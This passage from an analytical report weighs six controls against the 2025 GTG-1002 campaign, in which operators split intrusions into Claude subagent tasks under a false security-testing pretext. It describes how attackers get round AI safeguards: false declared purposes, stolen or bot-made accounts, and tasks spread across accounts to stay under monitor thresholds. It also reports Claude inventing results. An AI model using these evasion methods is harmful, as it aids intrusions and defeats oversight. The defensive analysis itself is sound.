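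He could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so that no model provider has a record of his requests. If the hardware raises his access cost to 40 and the chance of identification is again 10%, his total cost is 140. A weaker model would still be worth using if it reduced his expected gain to 160, but not if it reduced it to 120.

Whether an open-weight model is good enough for the attack therefore matters more than how far it trails the best commercial models. None of the intrusions in Anthropic's September 2026 report used the company's most powerful models. Anthropic also found that state-backed groups, criminals and hacktivists had all adopted the way of organising agents that it first described in November 2025. Anyone can now get much of the same structure by downloading free software such as PentAGI.

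If open-weight models trail commercial ones by a year, in December 2026 they would match the commercial models of December 2025, which came out after the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Controls on commercial accounts could then still keep intruders from using abilities that appeared during 2026, but not those that the 2025 campaign relied on.

Intruders' choices suggest that open-weight models are not yet a full replacement for Claude. The ShinyHunters affiliates and the hacktivist GTG-50029 used stolen Claude keys although they could have downloaded an open-weight model for free. GTG-50020 also tried to reach an unreleased Claude model. Intruders may use stolen keys partly because the victim pays for the computing, but these efforts make little sense unless the better model is worth a lot to them.

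Using an open-weight model doesn't make an operator impossible to identify either. The largest models need expensive machines, and an operator who rents them has to open or steal an account with a hosting company. If he uses someone else's unprotected AI server instead, he is less likely to be identified, but the traffic the victim has could still help identify him.

### Who pays for stricter identity rules?

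Identity checks make access harder for everyone, but honest users, unlike some intruders, won't buy stolen accounts to avoid them. Suppose a provider has 100,000 honest users and 100 intruders, and a new check costs each honest user $50 in time and trouble. If ten intruders give up and the other 90 switch to stolen accounts or open-weight models, the check has cost honest users $5 million in total, or $500,000 for each intruder who gave up.

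That could be worthwhile if the average intrusion does more damage than this. But the calculation leaves out people who can't pass the check at all, and the burden falls mostly on people the check doesn't protect.

A narrower rule would cost much less. If the provider checked only users who ask for help with tasks such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited, the 2,000 honest users among them would pay $100,000 in total. Even if only two intruders gave up, that would be $50,000 per intruder deterred, a tenth of the cost under the general rule. But an attack split into smaller tasks may contain nothing that triggers the check.

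## Would these controls have changed the 2025 espionage campaign?

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a good test for delegation records because its operators split their intrusions into subagent tasks and gave a false reason for them. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". VentureBeat, which interviewed Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, puts the number at four, about 13% of the targets.

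### How the campaign worked

The operators wrote a program that used MCP servers to connect Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to common security testing tools such as network scanners and password crackers. The program tracked each attack, gave tasks to Claude subagents and decided when to start the next phase. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
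| :- | :- | :- |
| 1. Setup | Little | Chose targets, posed as security-firm staff |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Listed services, login methods and possible weaknesses, for several targets at once | Almost nothing |
| 3. Finding a way in | Found flaws, wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the break-in |
| 4. Spreading | Collected passwords and certificates, tested where they worked | Reviewed them, approved access to sensitive systems |
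| 5. Taking data | Searched databases, sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Wrote up every phase | Probably handed the access to other teams |

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and get inside, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the review. Across both examples, Claude worked for three to ten hours and people worked for at most half an hour. Phase 4 would add to these totals, but Anthropic gives no times for it.

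Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company bases this on the number, speed and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second, but it doesn't show the calculation. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing in December 2025 that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). An automated system flagged the activity in mid-September, and people then investigated. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

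### What outside experts doubted

Several security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why Claude would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get flattery, refusals and hallucinations. But Anthropic's 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. Claude's invented passwords and the many failed intrusions fit the unreliability Tentler described.

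Ars Technica also questioned the value of so much automation if most of the attacks failed, and asked whether people using traditional methods would have done better. Nobody can tell from the published facts, because Anthropic gives no success rate for a human team attacking the same 30 targets.

The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the attackers used familiar tools. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he expected existing defences to detect most of them. Anthropic agrees that the tools were ordinary but argues that the attackers coordinated them in a new way.

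The most serious complaint was about missing evidence. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' network addresses or the traces left by their tools. Without these, other organisations couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them. A consultant quoted by The Stack summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI companies. Firms that weren't partners still had no indicators to search for.

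Anthropic is still the only source for most of what follows. If it overstated Claude's share of the work, blocking Claude would have hurt the operators less.

### What Anthropic hasn't said

Anthropic doesn't say how the operators registered their accounts, how many they had, or whether they stole any of them. In his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham says they used "many accounts", each running separate instances of Claude, and hid their traffic behind a private network. He doesn't say how many accounts there were or how they were registered.

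In his statement, Graham does give reasons for blaming China. Anthropic had technical evidence from that private network, the targets matched known Chinese interests, and the operators kept Chinese working hours, breaking for lunch and taking national holidays off. Another group could imitate the working hours. The network evidence may be stronger, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

It is also unclear how much of the planning Claude did. Anthropic writes that the operators' program used Claude to split attacks into tasks, but also that separate "orchestration logic" tracked the attack and combined the results. Anthropic could have seen the plan and the tasks together if a Claude session started its own subagents, but it received only the separate tasks if the operators' program divided the work. The comparison below assumes that the program divided most of the work, which is the harder case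 for Anthropic.

### Rules for the comparison

The test for each control is to add it to the campaign and change nothing else, so the targets, Claude's abilities and Anthropic's monitoring stay as they were in September 2025. The test assumes that the control works as designed and that everyone who needs to run it does so. It follows the control through the campaign's six phases, then allows the operators to respond with the resources they had shown, which included custom software, many accounts and a private network.

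A control can have four useful effects:

- It prevents the campaign if Claude can't carry out the intrusions.
- It slows the campaign if the operators need more time, money or people.
- It exposes the campaign sooner if somebody notices in less than the two weeks or so that Anthropic needed.
- It only documents the campaign if investigators get a better record afterwards.

Exposing the campaign earlier might not have prevented the first theft. If an intrusion takes three to ten hours of machine work, an alarm on the second day could come too late. It would then protect only organisations that hadn't yet been broken into, and the operators were working on several at once.

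The facts about the campaign come from Anthropic's disclosures. Everything below about how a control would have changed the campaign is inference, because nobody can rerun it with that control added.

### Signed chains between subagents

If every agent in the campaign had signed each handover, the operators would still have controlled the root of the chain. In phase 1, they could have invented a principal with permission for everything. In phases 2 to 6, the subagents would have signed for their tasks with keys from the operators' program.

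In Alice's test, the scanning tool belonged to another company, which could refuse a bad delegation chain. GTG-1002 ran its tools on its own testing machines, behind its own MCP servers, so it had no reason to make them refuse its operators' tasks. The targets had good reason to refuse the intrusion, but they received ordinary network traffic, which doesn't include a delegation record.

That leaves Anthropic as the only outside party that could have asked for the chain. Anthropic already knew which account had sent a subagent's task. From the chain, it would also have learned that the task came from the operators' program and that the program acted for whoever the operators had named.

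Claude already kept records of the campaign in files listing the services it had discovered, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack, so that operators could resume work after a break. Signatures would have made these records harder to alter, but the operators had no reason to show them to anyone. Signed chains would at most have documented the campaign, and only if Anthropic had kept a copy. The operators could respond by signing under false names.

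Signed chains would have helped more if GTG-1002 had taken over another firm's planner, but nothing that Anthropic has published suggests that this happened.

### Verified identity at sign-up

An identity check would have applied in phase 1, when the operators needed accounts, and whenever they had to replace a banned one. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* dates Anthropic's ID checks for some consumer accounts to April 2026, about seven months after the campaign. Anthropic now also asks organisations for a legal name, an address and a business registration number.

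The effect depends on how the operators got their accounts, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed. If they opened them under invented names, an identity check on every account would have slowed them, because twenty personal accounts would have needed about twenty people with real documents. If they stole the accounts or rented them from a reseller, the check would have had almost no effect.

Even in the first case, the check probably wouldn't have prevented the campaign. A state-backed group can recruit people to open accounts or register a real company. That takes longer than inventing a name, and it leaves documents that investigators can follow. But once the group had enough verified accounts, phases 2 to 6 would have gone ahead as they did.

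### A declared purpose

The operators had already given Claude a false purpose, so a compulsory field for it would have contained the same lie.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request to find one's own weaknesses should immediately raise a flag. Such a rule could have flagged GTG-1002 in phase 1, but it would also have flagged Alice and every other honest tester. Anthropic would then have needed another way to tell them apart.

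A declared purpose is more useful if the provider keeps comparing it with what the agents do. In phase 5, Claude sorted stolen data by intelligence value. In the database example, it also created a hidden user account for later access. A tester may need to prove that an intruder could open a database, but has little reason to search it for valuable secrets. A monitor checking for such mismatches might have exposed the campaign sooner, although only after the break-in.

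The operators could respond by declaring a broader purpose. The Red Team tier of Anthropic's current programme for vetted security work covers "adversary emulation", in which testers imitate a real attacker. Sorting stolen files could pass as part of such an exercise. Anthropic asks applicants to describe their security work, but applicants write that description themselves. The operators could also give the sorting to a session that had no information about where the files came from.

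### Authorization signed by the target's owner

Suppose Claude could examine a system's public services without permission, but needed a permit signed by the system's owner before it tested a flaw, tried a password or copied data. Phase 2 would still have gone ahead. In phase 3, the operators would have needed signatures from the roughly 30 organisations they were trying to steal from. Posing as security-firm staff would no longer have been enough, because, unlike real testers, they had no client who could sign the permit.

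On these assumptions, the permit would have prevented Claude's part in phases 3 to 5, so the four intrusions would not have happened as they did. Of the six controls, only the permit could have stopped all four before the break-in.

These controls would work only if Claude, or a filter that watches its work, recognised that a task needs a permit and identified the system it affects. That is demanding, because a small task may reveal neither. For example, someone can ask Claude to explain an error message without saying whose server produced it.

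The operators also ran the tools, so they could have told Claude that the target was their own practice machine. Anthropic couldn't have checked this from the network traffic, which went from the operators' machines to the target. The permit would be more reliable if the provider or another independent company ran the tools on its own machines and could see where the traffic was going. But GTG-1002 could have chosen not to use such a service.

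Losing Claude wouldn't have ended the group's espionage either. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that, by a preliminary estimate, Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Without it, the group could have hired more people, attacked fewer targets or used a model that doesn't require permits. The control would have prevented the campaign that Anthropic described but only slowed the group behind it.

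### A shared root identifier

Klein told VentureBeat that each query looked legitimate in isolation: "Only in aggregate did the attack pattern emerge." A shared root identifier addresses this problem, but only if the operators can't assign it themselves.

If Anthropic had assigned one identifier to each account, it would have learned almost nothing, because it already knew which account sent each request. An identifier helps only if it connects different accounts, for example all those belonging to one verified company.

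Suppose a monitor raises an alarm after four linked steps of an intrusion. An operator spreads ten steps over four accounts, with three in each of two accounts and two in each of the others. No account reaches four steps, so the monitor raises no alarm. If a shared identifier linked the steps across accounts, the monitor would raise the alarm at the fourth step, perhaps during reconnaissance in phase 2.

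That could have exposed GTG-1002 sooner, but by less than two weeks, because Anthropic detected the campaign within that time without such an identifier. The number of intrusions this would have prevented depends on when they happened, and Anthropic hasn't published those dates. A low threshold would also flag honest testers, because their work includes the same steps.

The operators' easiest response would be to register the accounts under unrelated companies or to divide the work between Claude and another provider's model. They would then need several convincing identities, or would have to adapt their program to the second model and compare results from both.

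### Machine-bound credentials in the victims' networks

The last control, which the targets would have to apply, is to make each credential work only on the machine it was issued to. In phase 4, Claude extracted certificates from configuration files and tested stolen credentials on internal services, databases and logging systems. With this control in place, copies of those credentials would not have worked from any other machine.

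A certificate normally works with a private key, but if both are stored in the same file, an intruder can copy them. To prevent this, the key has to stay in a security chip that can create signatures without releasing it.

This control wouldn't have affected phases 1 to 3, because the operators entered through flaws in the targets' software. It would have made phase 4 much harder and kept the operators out of some of the databases in phase 5. It would also have made phase 6 less useful, because a list of stolen credentials is of little use to the next team if none of them works on its machines.

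An intruder can still use a credential on the machine where it belongs. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. Such requests come from the right machine, so a check that covers only the sending machine would accept them. An intruder with enough access can also create a new account, as Claude did in the database example, and get valid credentials for it. A target would therefore also have to restrict who can create accounts and register machines.

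Machine-bound credentials would have slowed the campaign at every target that used them. They would have prevented theft where a copied credential was the only way to reach the data, but Anthropic doesn't say how often this was true. Unlike the provider's controls, they work the same way whether the intruder uses Claude, an open-weight model or no AI at all.

### Results

In the table, the second column contains what Anthropic has documented about the campaign. The other columns are inference.

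| Control | Documented in the campaign | Probable effect | Main assumption | Likely counter-move |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Signed chains | The operators ran the orchestrator and the tools | Only documented | Anthropic keeps a copy | Sign false names |
| Verified identity | Many accounts, origin undisclosed | Slowed, or no effect | The operators opened the accounts themselves | Steal accounts, recruit people, register a company |
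| Declared purpose | The operators claimed to be defensive testers | Only documented; perhaps exposed sooner in phase 5 | Anthropic compares the purpose with what the agents do | Declare a broader purpose |
| Owner's authorization | No sign that anyone asked the targets | Prevented from phase 3 | Claude or a filter can identify the real target | Disguise the target, switch models, use more people |
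| Shared root identifier | Tasks spread over many accounts | Exposed sooner, by less than two weeks | The identifier connects accounts and the operators can't choose it | Use unrelated identities or several providers |
| Machine-bound credentials | Claude copied and reused credentials | Slowed from phase 4; some thefts prevented | Keys can't leave the machine | Work from that machine, create new accounts |

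How much each control would have helped depends mostly on who runs the check. GTG-1002 controlled the orchestrator, the tools, the instructions to the subagents and its own records, so any control placed there needed the operators' cooperation. The group didn't control Claude or, at first, the targets' networks. A check in either place could block a task or a login, however well the operators had prepared their documentation.

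Testing one control at a time also understates what some of them could do together. A root identifier is easy to avoid if new accounts are easy to open, and an identity check loses much of its value if nobody connects the accounts that pass it. With both, an operator who wants ten unconnected accounts needs ten unconnected identities. If the monitor ignored scans covered by an owner's permit, it could use a lower threshold without raising as many false alarms about honest testers.

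### Did attackers make these moves in 2026?

Anthropic's September 2026 report allows a rough check of the predicted counter-moves, but it covers only notable cases that Anthropic detected, and most of the attackers weren't responding to the exact controls in the table.

The prediction about accounts is the best supported. A hacktivist and several criminal groups used stolen keys to run their attacks, so a check at sign-up would have identified the keys' owners instead of the attackers. Other attackers defeated identity checks. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that later attacked AI companies, used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, pass automated identity checks and keep the accounts for later use. Anthropic doesn't report that the group did this with Claude accounts.

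There is also good evidence that intruders use these counter-moves inside victims' networks. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, automatically registered its own devices with the organisations it had broken into. Binding a credential to such a device ties it to the intruder's machine, which protects the intruder's access. The group also ran scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens, so short token lifetimes alone wouldn't have stopped it.

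Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which invite outsiders to look for flaws under published rules and pay them for what they find. One criminal claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. If a provider accepted such a programme as the owner's permit, an intruder could use it to get through phase 3. The permit would have to exclude data theft, and somebody would have to enforce that limit in phase 5.

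Any control that relies on exposing an intrusion earlier can still be too slow. In another case in the same report, criminals used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A monitor that needed a day to connect their tasks would have exposed them only after they had taken control.

The 2026 cases don't test the prediction about disguised targets, because no attacker in the report had to get past a requirement for the owner's signature. So nobody yet knows how often a model or filter could identify the real target from a small piece of the work.
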